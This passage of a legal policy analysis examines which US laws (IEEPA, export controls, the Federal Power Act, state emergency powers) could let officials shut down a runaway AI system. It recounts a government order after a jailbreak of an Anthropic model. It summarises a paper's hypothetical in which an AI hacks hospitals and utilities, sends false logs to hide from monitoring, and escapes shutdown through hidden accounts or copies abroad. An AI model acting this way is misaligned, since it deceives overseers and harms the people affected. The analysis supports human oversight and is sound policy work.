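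None of the bans took effect. TikTok sued on the day the list appeared, and Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the app-store ban on September 27, hours before it was due to start. In the *Marland* case, brought by three people who made videos on the app, the Pennsylvania court suspended the whole list on October 30. On December 7, in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Nichols also suspended the bans that his first order had not covered.

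The two courts used different tests. The Pennsylvania judge looked at the effect of the bans, which would have stopped more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with each other and with users abroad. Nichols looked at their purpose. The government said it wanted to keep users' data from reaching China and to stop Chinese propaganda, and he concluded that both aims concerned information. He suggested that the government might lawfully shut down the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs alongside its newspapers, but could not shut it down to stop it from publishing news, even if the order went to the paper's ink suppliers or hosting companies.

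Under Nichols's test, an order to stop an AI system from breaking into hospital networks should survive, because it targets the system's conduct. An order to stop a chatbot from giving foreign users instructions for making a weapon would be much more vulnerable to challenge, because its purpose would be to stop information. The Pennsylvania court's test is worse for the government in both cases, because shutting down a popular AI service would stop it from sending text and images across borders, whatever the reason for the shutdown.

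The exemption for personal communications might matter less here than it did for TikTok. Nichols held that the exemption protected messages between users, even though TikTok profited from carrying them, because no value passed between the participants. A paying chatbot customer exchanges messages with the developer's own product, so the government could argue that the communication involves a transfer of value. No court in the TikTok cases decided whether that argument is correct.

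It is also unclear whether a model's weights are informational materials, which the Act exempts. A developer can publish weights as a file of numbers, which favors the exemption, but people mainly use them to operate a machine. The exemption does not protect certain exports that the government controls for security reasons. Export controls are a separate body of law, and the government used them against Anthropic in a June 2026 directive. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) discusses that directive.

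Nichols's second reason for suspending the bans was that Commerce had not considered an obvious alternative, waiting to see whether ByteDance sold TikTok's American business under a separate order. The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to show that they weighed reasonable alternatives. In the test case, Commerce or Treasury would need to explain why a narrower order, such as one to disconnect the system from the internet, would not be enough. A president could avoid this requirement by signing the detailed order himself, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to him, but he would still have to stay within IEEPA.

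### Learning Resources v. Trump

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 20, 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court's first ruling on IEEPA tariffs, six justices held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress grants tariff powers explicitly and with limits, and that no earlier president had found such a power in IEEPA. The Court expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

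The government has a good argument that the case does not affect a shutdown. Officials would rely on the words "prevent or prohibit" rather than "regulate", and would not be raising revenue. The majority gave blocked imports and prohibited transactions as examples of what the Act allows. The dissenters, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, wrote that nobody in the case disputed the president's power to impose total embargoes. If a president can ban all trade with a country, he can presumably ban one company from using foreign-owned chips.

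The developer would rely on another sentence in the opinion, in which Roberts wrote that each of the Act's verbs describes an action for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American data center that serves American customers fits neither description well. The developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires a president who claims an extraordinary power to show clear authorization from Congress. Roberts applied the doctrine to the Act and refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, though only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

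The major questions doctrine might have more support in a shutdown case. The three dissenters have applied it before, and Justice Kavanaugh's dissent opposed applying it to tariffs partly because they involve foreign affairs. That objection would be weaker if the president closed an American company's site because of an accident in Texas. But some judges might not see a major question in closing one data center, which is much less significant than tariffs that the government expected to reduce the deficit by $4 trillion.

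The ruling probably doesn't affect ordinary blocking orders. But it makes a shutdown based on a foreign minority shareholding harder to defend in court, because the government would be asking judges to read a large new domestic power into the vague phrase "any interest".

The tariff litigation also shows that an unlawful order can stay in force during appeals. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their decisions while the government appealed, and it kept collecting the tariffs until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The TikTok bans, by contrast, never took effect. A developer could not be sure whether a shutdown order would be blocked or stay in force during a legal challenge, and even a few weeks of shutdown might be enough for officials' purposes.

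### The technology supply-chain rules

The U.S. Department of Commerce has a standing program under IEEPA for technology from hostile countries. It rests on Executive Order 13873 of May 2019, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in American information and communications technology. The department's final rules, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024), let it review transactions involving technology or services from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The adversaries include China and Russia but not the Gulf monarchies.

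If a data center used Chinese network switches or cooling controls, the Commerce Department could prohibit the transactions that supplied or maintained them. That might shut down the site if the equipment were hard to replace. The rules would not apply to American-designed chips made in Taiwan merely because officials feared the AI system running on them.

The procedure is too slow for an emergency. Commerce investigates and issues an initial determination, and the companies then have 30 days to respond, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The department has up to 180 days from serving the initial determination to make a final one, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Final Determination* lets the Secretary extend that deadline. The result can be a prohibition, permission, or permission with conditions. Commerce could decide sooner, but the rules are designed for a contested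 review of a supplier rather than a same-day order.

Commerce used this process to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024, but it let Kaspersky keep updating existing customers' software until the end of September so that those customers could find a replacement.

The program is more useful before a crisis than during one. Companies under investigation must produce records on demand, so Commerce could learn which sites depend on an adversary's equipment. The department could then require a company to replace the equipment or accept conditions on its use. For an urgent halt, the president would do better to issue a new executive order directly under IEEPA.

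### A domestic company and a domestic threat

The Act separately requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property. In the test case, the Gulf fund's shares may count as a foreign interest, but they don't make a loss of control in Texas a foreign threat. If foreign hackers seized a system owned entirely by Americans, the threat would be foreign, but breaking in would not give the hackers a property interest in the chips. Treasury could freeze the hackers' own assets and forbid Americans to provide them services, but the order would not cover the machines they had taken over.

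If the Gulf fund sold its shares, officials in the test case would have few options. They might find a foreign customer whose service they could cut off or a foreign lender whose repayments they could freeze, but neither order would stop the system. IEEPA gives the president no power to order the shutdown, even if he declares an emergency, because the developer is American, the chips are American-owned and the danger began on the site.

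## What did the June 2026 order against Anthropic show?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and by about 10 p.m. the company had withdrawn both from every customer. The department relied on export controls, which require neither a declared emergency nor foreign-owned property. The case shows that an American agency can bind an AI developer within a working day. It is a weaker precedent for shutting down a data center, because the order limited only who could use the models and would have let Anthropic keep offering them to Americans.

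### From Amazon's warning to the letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use for hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

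Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak on Thursday, June 11, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The timeline for the next day comes mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

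| Friday, June 12 (Eastern time) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Bessent, the White House chief of staff and other senior officials meet about the model | Politico |
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | Politico, citing a person close to Anthropic |
| 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Axios, citing an Anthropic source |
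| Afternoon | Amodei joins three calls with officials but doesn't agree to withdraw the model | Politico |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access | Axios |

The two sides disagree about the 90-minute deadline. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate and had used export controls as a last resort. A person close to Anthropic replied that officials never asked for cooperation and only set a deadline. More than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, enough time for both an ultimatum and a long argument.

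In either version, the 90-minute deadline had no legal force. It would have expired at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before Commerce put anything in writing. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) treats the 90 minutes as time to comply with the order itself, but Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately.

How long the government took to issue the order depends on when officials decided to act. It took less than a working day if they decided at the morning meeting, a little over four hours if they had decided by the 1 p.m. call, and possibly less if they decided only after Amodei's last refusal. But officials had probably done some of the groundwork already. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

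Anthropic then took at most about four hours and 40 minutes to withdraw the models. About nine hours passed between the first call and the loss of access.

### How a letter can bind a company in an afternoon

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American law on exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. If an item requires a license, a company may not export it until BIS grants one.

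BIS usually creates a license requirement by publishing a rule. It can also notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for a particular export. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or invite comments first. It has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Nvidia received some as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

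These letters also require little coordination inside the government. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal approval. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review. A DPA directive, by contrast, needs a written determination from another department and a plan from Commerce.

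The order could cover foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa counts as a foreign person, but a permanent resident doesn't.

Court review is limited. The U.S. Code exempts the government's functions under the Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on public comment and judicial review. A developer therefore couldn't argue that Commerce had failed to consider an obvious alternative, which was one of the arguments that helped TikTok. It could still argue that an order violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress had granted.

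Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made the second argument when it sued on June 23. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). The government lifted the controls a week later, which let it argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

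### The grounds in the letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required a license to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's statement that evening mentioned only "national security authorities", but journalists obtained the letter within days. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter.

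The first is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a license because an item might reach foreign military-intelligence users. It covers only some countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that officials saw a risk of such users obtaining the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026). Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). But a risk from China doesn't explain why a Canadian would need a license, and Lutnick didn't say which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

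The second ground is section 4817 of the Act, which concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Section 4817 suits a worldwide order better, because it isn't confined to particular countries, and it expressly lets Commerce begin by informing one person that a license is required.

However, the U.S. Code limits this power to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick on June 18 whether he had complied (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Kessler's testimony makes it doubtful that he had, unless an earlier identification was broad enough to include the models.

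Congress also wrote IEEPA's exemptions into section 4817, the power that Lutnick used, so it prevents Commerce from controlling informational materials or anything else IEEPA exempts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the export regulations lack the exemption for informational materials, which is true of the regulations in general but not of section 4817. The arguments over TikTok could therefore come up again in a challenge to export controls on a chatbot.

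Lutnick said little about the factual basis for the order. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics about the security concern, and the House members asked what evidence supported the order and what would persuade him to lift it. The order would last until BIS revised or withdrew it.

### Is using a model an export?

Fable 5 customers send requests and receive answers, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic uses. Whether Commerce could control that exchange depends on what it counts as the exported technology. Rozenshtein (2026) considers three possibilities in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

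The model's weights fit the law best, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with the weights directly. Commerce could instead control dangerous answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on every foreign user would be harder to defend. The broadest option is to treat any use of the model as an export, which is how Mayer Brown reads the letter.

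This reading conflicts with Commerce's past position. BIS concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to some remote use, which suggests members thought existing law didn't cover such use.

Commerce's best reply is that a foreign user could extract some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In a process called distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though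 engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Commerce has a reasonable case for controlling the weights but a weak one for controlling ordinary use. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible before the letter became public. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy group LawAI, later told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

### The dispute over the danger

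Administration officials said they had acted on a serious and demonstrated risk. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials told Politico that they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defenses (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)).

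Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor flaws. The company said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its errors. It later tested eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce the exploit from Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

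Anthropic did not deny that the government should be able to block an unsafe model. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that the standard used against Fable would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied it to everyone.

Egan's legal analysis, written before the letter became public, correctly identified the Export Control Reform Act as the likely authority. He found nothing new in the use of a private letter, but he considered this one's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world, while earlier letters had concerned particular counterparties. He noted that the administration had promised to rescind the previous government's AI export rule as too burdensome, and that nobody had explained why it singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected a link to the company's dispute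 with the Pentagon. Egan concluded that Commerce may have no option except more private orders to individual companies unless the government adopts broader AI safety rules.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On June 26 Lutnick partly relaxed the order, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, and their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

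By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised the government computing power for testing and earlier access to future models. The government secured these changes in 18 days, much less time than most lawsuits take to reach a judgment.

The order may also have made later requests more persuasive. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request. Perez attributes the delay to voluntary agreements, since no law required it. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

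### What Anthropic could have kept running

The letter did not require Anthropic to switch off any machines, delete the weights or stop training, and it did not bar American employees from using the two models. The phrase "transfer (in-country)" does not cover transfers between Americans in the United States, because in the export regulations it means a transfer within a foreign country, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. Lutnick's second letter fits this reading, because it restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff and did not mention its American staff.

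Anthropic had no quick way to verify its customers' citizenship or residence. A developer that already did so could have cut off foreigners and continued to serve everyone else, and its data centers might have run almost as before. If more developers adopt such checks, another letter of this kind would be less likely to take a model offline entirely.

Anthropic also chose to comply. It disagreed with the order but had government partnerships and a planned stock market listing to protect. The nine-hour timeline would therefore be a poor guide to how long a shutdown takes when the company resists.

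### The same letter to a developer that refuses

In the test case, Commerce could send the developer a similar letter the day it decided to act. Export law depends on who receives the technology rather than who owns it, so Commerce would not need the foreign property interest that IEEPA requires. But an American developer's loss of control doesn't in itself create a risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain the system, so Commerce would have to rely mainly on section 4817 and show that the government had properly identified the technology.

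Even a valid letter would not stop the system, because the developer could exclude foreign customers and employees and keep running it on all 300 megawatts for Americans or for its own research. The order might also make the danger worse, since, as Rozenshtein points out, a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The letter would be more useful for keeping the model in the country. Sending the weights to a server near Frankfurt is an export in the ordinary sense, so Commerce would not need its doubtful theory about remote use. The letter could therefore stop the developer from moving its work abroad to avoid an American shutdown, but it would not stop an AI system that had already escaped its developer's control from copying itself abroad.

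If the developer ignored the letter and kept serving foreigners, the government could seek the "prompt criminal and civil penalties" that Lutnick threatened in June. Commerce might get a quicker result by warning the cloud company that it risked liability if it kept hosting the service, because the Act makes it unlawful to aid or permit a violation. The cloud company probably couldn't tell which of the developer's users were foreign, so it might suspend the whole account.

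The suspension would stop the system at the test site, but only because the cloud company had chosen to do more than the law required. The DPA's liability shield would not protect the cloud company if the developer sued for breach of contract. The developer could also remove the reason for the suspension by cutting off its foreign users while keeping the system running for Americans.

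## Can officials order the electricity or the network cut?

Officials who can't stop the developer directly could turn to the companies that supply the site's electricity and network connection, but no federal law clearly lets them order those companies to cut service. Congress wrote the two federal emergency powers over electricity to keep the grid running, and the president can close fiber lines only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. State governors have broader powers over private property and can use them within a day, but using them against a data center would be legally untested.

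### Section 202(c) and the power to compel supply

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy issue orders during a war or an electricity emergency. The U.S. Code lists the possible causes of an emergency as a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, "or other causes". The Secretary can act without notice or a hearing and, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE's Use of Federal Power Act Emergency Authority*, without waiting for a utility to apply. He could therefore sign an order within hours.

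The section limits what an order may require. It covers temporary connections between facilities and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy", but doesn't mention disconnection. The government could argue that a power over delivery includes deciding who receives electricity, so the Secretary could tell a utility to serve everyone except the data center. That argument is plausible during a shortage, because cutting off one large customer leaves more electricity for the rest. When there is plenty of power, it has the same weakness as the argument that the DPA's power to "allocate" chips lets the government leave them idle.

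The words "other causes" probably don't broaden officials' authority much. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things similar to the items before it, and every item in this list concerns the supply of electricity. The phrase would cover a cyberattack that disabled power plants, but probably not a runaway AI system at a site with enough electricity.

Past orders under section 202(c) have mostly let power plants exceed the limits in their pollution permits. The shortest order identified in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* covered 17 generating units in Texas for four hours on each of two days in September 2023. The longest series of orders ran from June 2017 to March 2019. In keeping with this history, the section shields companies only from environmental claims, so a utility that cut off a data center under it could still face a suit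 for breach of contract.

### The 2026 orders on backup generators

In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright began using section 202(c) to let grid operators move large customers, including data centers, onto their own backup generators. Hoplamazian (2026), in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*, counted six such authorizations between May and July. They went to PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic, and to Southwest Power Pool, which operates from Montana to Louisiana. Neither operator had used the authority when she wrote, though in early July PJM warned large customers to be ready to switch within 15 minutes. The department issued another order in October, as Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*.

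These orders come closer than any other federal action to taking data centers off the grid, but they are meant to keep both the grid and the data centers running. They also fit the statute's wording, because a site that starts its generators is generating electricity. To shut the site down, the Secretary would have to forbid it to generate, and nothing in section 202(c) clearly allows that. An order like these would help the operator by lifting the pollution limits on its generators.

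Grid operators have little standing authority of their own to cut power to data centers. In the summer of 2026, PJM proposed a procedure that would force data centers onto backup generators when electricity supplies ran dangerously low. It acknowledged that it did not currently have the authority to curtail their power, according to a Reuters report quoted by Slashdot.

### Grid security emergencies

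Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to deal with attacks on the grid. Its powers can be used only after the president signs a written determination that a "grid security emergency" exists or is imminent. The U.S. Code defines this as a physical attack on critical parts of the high-voltage grid, or a malicious electronic act, electromagnetic pulse or solar storm that disrupts the electronics on which the grid's reliability depends. The attack or disruption must significantly harm that reliability.

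The Secretary of Energy may then order whatever measures he judges necessary to protect or restore the grid. eCFR's *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018) calls for an emergency meeting inside the department and, where practicable, consultation with utilities and with Canada and Mexico. But the Secretary can use a different procedure if circumstances require it, so he could probably issue an order within a few hours of the president's determination. The order expires after 15 days unless the president makes a new written determination and the Secretary reissues it.

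The people whom the Secretary can order to act include the national and regional bodies that oversee grid reliability, and "any owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. A 300-megawatt data center connected to the high-voltage grid is arguably a user. If an AI system at the site were attacking power companies, the Secretary could therefore order the cloud company to disconnect the system or switch off the machines, instead of relying on the utility to cut the supply.

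Lawyers would still argue over whether software can commit a "malicious act" when no human intended the attack. The definition doesn't settle this, though a court would probably not want to leave the grid undefended on that ground. A simpler objection in the test case is that officials have no evidence that the system threatens the grid. An attack on hospitals wouldn't be enough, because the definition covers only harm to electric infrastructure.

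### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas law expressly provides for cutting power to data centers. Governor Greg Abbott signed the law, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025, after forecasts of rapid growth in electricity demand. Its co-author, Senator Phil King, told a hearing that he wanted to prevent another Storm Uri, the 2021 winter storm in which more than 200 Texans died after losing electricity, according to The Spokesman-Review. The law left many details to the state's Public Utility Commission.

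According to the Compute Law Blog, the law covers customers above about 75 megawatts, so the test site would be large enough. Large sites that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their load when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders blackouts to prevent a wider failure. When such blackouts are approaching, ERCOT can also have utilities tell large customers to reduce demand or switch to backup generators.

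Under this law, ERCOT can order the use of this equipment only when the grid is short of power. To stop an AI system on a mild day with ample supply, ERCOT would have to declare an emergency that didn't exist, and the developer could use ERCOT's own published supply figures to prove it. If a real shortage coincided with the danger, ERCOT could lawfully cut the site's load, but it would have no reason to single out one data center, and its authority would end with the shortage. The law would therefore help a shutdown mainly by ensuring that a utility already had the switch if it received a valid order from some other source.

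A utility might also be able to cut the power under its ordinary service rules. The Texas commission's rules let a utility disconnect a customer without notice while a "known dangerous condition" exists. The commission presumably meant hazards such as faulty wiring, so a utility that applied the phrase to dangerous software would be taking a considerable legal risk.

### Closing the network

Cutting a data center's network links would leave its computers running but stop most of the ways an AI system could harm people elsewhere. The U.S. president's main power to do this comes from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which sets different conditions for using it on radio and wire communications.

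The president may close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, or "a state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency". The president can use this power quickly and in a wide range of emergencies. In a data center, it would cover satellite terminals and microwave links. It would not cover the computers just because electronics give off radio waves, since the only other devices it covers are emitting devices that could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles.

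To use the power over wire communication, the president must first proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". Congress added this power in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor, and did not extend it to other national emergencies. The Act defines wire communication to include transmission by cable "or other like connection" and the facilities and services incidental to it. Fiber lines and the rooms where they enter a building easily fit that definition. A hall full of AI chips is much harder to classify as a wire facility, because the chips mostly perform calculations.

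Most of a large data center's traffic travels by fiber, so the narrower trigger, war or the threat of war, matters most. The president could plausibly proclaim a threat of war if a hostile state had seized the AI system and was using it against American networks. He could not honestly do so in the test case, which is an American company's accident and involves no enemy. He could proclaim a national emergency and close the site's satellite backup, but the fiber connection would keep working.

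A valid wire order would still have to go to every carrier that serves the building, and to the cloud company if it owns private lines. A company that willfully disobeys faces a penalty of only $5,000, though individuals can go to prison for a year. Carriers would probably comply anyway, because they depend on federal regulators.

### What governors can take or close

State emergency laws are less specialized. A governor who declares an emergency can then issue orders with the force of law, often on the same day.

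| State | Trigger | Power over private property |
|---|---|---|
| California | Disaster or "extreme peril" to people and property in the state, with cyberterrorism among the listed causes | Commandeer property for its reasonable value, and use all the state's police power in the affected area |
| Texas | Actual or imminent severe or widespread harm from any natural or man-made cause, including a "cybersecurity event" | Commandeer or use property, with compensation, and control who occupies premises in the disaster area |
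| Virginia | An actual or threatened emergency, natural or man-made, that may cause substantial harm | Control, restrict, allocate or regulate the use and sale of goods, services and resources |

All three governors closed private businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic in March 2020. The orders covered whole categories, such as gyms and restaurant dining rooms, because their ordinary activity spread the disease. If a governor closed one named data center, the developer could argue that the governor had punished it without a hearing. But the pandemic orders show that governors can use these statutes to stop an activity as well as to obtain supplies.

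Texas law fits the test case best, because an "imminent threat" from a man-made cause is enough to justify a disaster proclamation. The governor could proclaim a disaster in the county, commandeer the site and send state police to the gate. The order would cover the whole property, including the generators. The state would owe compensation, and the developer would argue that the power to commandeer property "to cope with a disaster" requires the state to put the property to use. The governor would reply that he needed control of the machines to switch them off, which is a respectable argument on the statute's wording.

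Federal law can block a governor's emergency orders on electricity. In early 2001, during California's electricity crisis, Governor Gray Davis commandeered two utilities' contracts for future power deliveries. Later that year, the Ninth Circuit held in *Duke Energy Trading and Marketing v. Davis* that federal electricity law overrode his orders. The decision concerned wholesale contracts in a market that federal regulators supervised, so it would not necessarily stop a governor from ordering a data center's local connection cut. It would matter more if a governor tried to rearrange the region's power supply.

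Location also limits governors' powers. California's definition requires peril within the state, and the other two laws are meant to protect the state's own residents. If an AI system in a Virginia data center were harming only people in Oregon, Virginia's governor would have difficulty declaring an emergency, and Oregon's governor would have no authority over the data center.

### The Brown University paper

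In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), Colgan, Bradley and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could both quickly and lawfully stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, they see the courts as the realistic route (the next section covers court orders) and the grid as at best "a weak backstop".

The paper ranks electrical disconnection last among six possible responses because it is the costliest and least precise.

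| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer or the company deploying the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Voluntary network disconnection and canceling credentials | Developer or cloud company | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
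| Shutting down the site | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Compelled network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges and the site's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system moves abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's original developer can't control the adapted system or switch it off.

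The paper deliberately uses a case of this size. The system is dangerous enough to justify a shutdown, but officials can identify the machines it runs on, and it can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. The paper accepts that cutting the power would probably fail if the system could copy itself faster than officials could obtain an order.

A shutdown order could go wrong in several ways, including trouble locating the system, backup power, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply. The legal uncertainty comes from laws written for different problems. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) argues that electricity rules weren't designed for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial customer, or for computing at one site that could harm people thousands of miles away.

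The paper is persuasive about federal law. Section 202(c) allows fast action, but it authorizes orders to supply electricity rather than cut it off, and section 215A requires a threat to the grid. The paper's conclusion about state officials may be too strong, at least for Texas, where a governor could commandeer a site on the day he declared a disaster. A court might later find that order unlawful, so the paper is right that officials can't count on it, but the statute's wording gives the governor a real chance of winning.

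### Backup generators

An order to a utility binds only the utility, so the data center operator could still legally start its own generators. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

Virginia has the country's largest concentration of data centers, and some have run without grid power. In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, and the data centers it served ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. In July 2026, a group of sites in Northern Virginia abruptly left the grid and switched to their own supply, Hoplamazian reports. About 3 percent of the demand on PJM's system disappeared at once.

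To close this gap, officials need a second order forbidding the operator to run its generators. A DPA directive could do this, though it would have the legal weaknesses already described. So could a section 215A order in a genuine grid emergency, or a governor's order taking the whole site. But officials who can validly order the operator to stop its generators can probably also order it to stop the computers, and would then have little need for the utility to cut the power.

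### Comply first, litigate later

The best argument against the Brown paper's conclusion is that a utility might not insist on clear legal authority in a grave emergency. If the president told its chief executive that an AI system was disabling hospitals, the company could cut the power and settle the legal questions later. Utilities depend on public regulators for their rates and permits, and they have no stake in the developer's business. Anthropic had much more to lose in June 2026, and it still withdrew two models within five hours of receiving an order it disputed.

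Federal officials have planned for this kind of cooperation before. In 2006 they adopted a voluntary procedure, Standard Operating Procedure 303, for having wireless carriers shut down mobile service in an emergency, such as a threat to detonate a bomb by phone. The common law gives some protection to people who damage property to prevent a public disaster. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court refused damages to a man whose house the local magistrate had blown up to stop a fire from spreading across San Francisco.

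Colgan and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that people might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a "civilizational emergency", but they rest their case on the more moderate danger in their example. In that situation, the utility's lawyers would have time to ask what law required the disconnection and who would pay if the officials were wrong. The utility would lack the DPA's broad protection from damages unless officials also issued an order under that Act. A judge might reject a necessity defense if the harm was uncertain and a narrower step, such as disconnecting the network, was available.

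The test case is closer to this moderate danger than to a catastrophe, because officials have only a belief that the developer disputes. A cautious utility would probably ask for a written order before cutting the power. If it did cut the power, the cloud company would still have to decide whether to start the generators, because an order to the utility would not cover that decision.

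## What can an American court order, and what can it undo?

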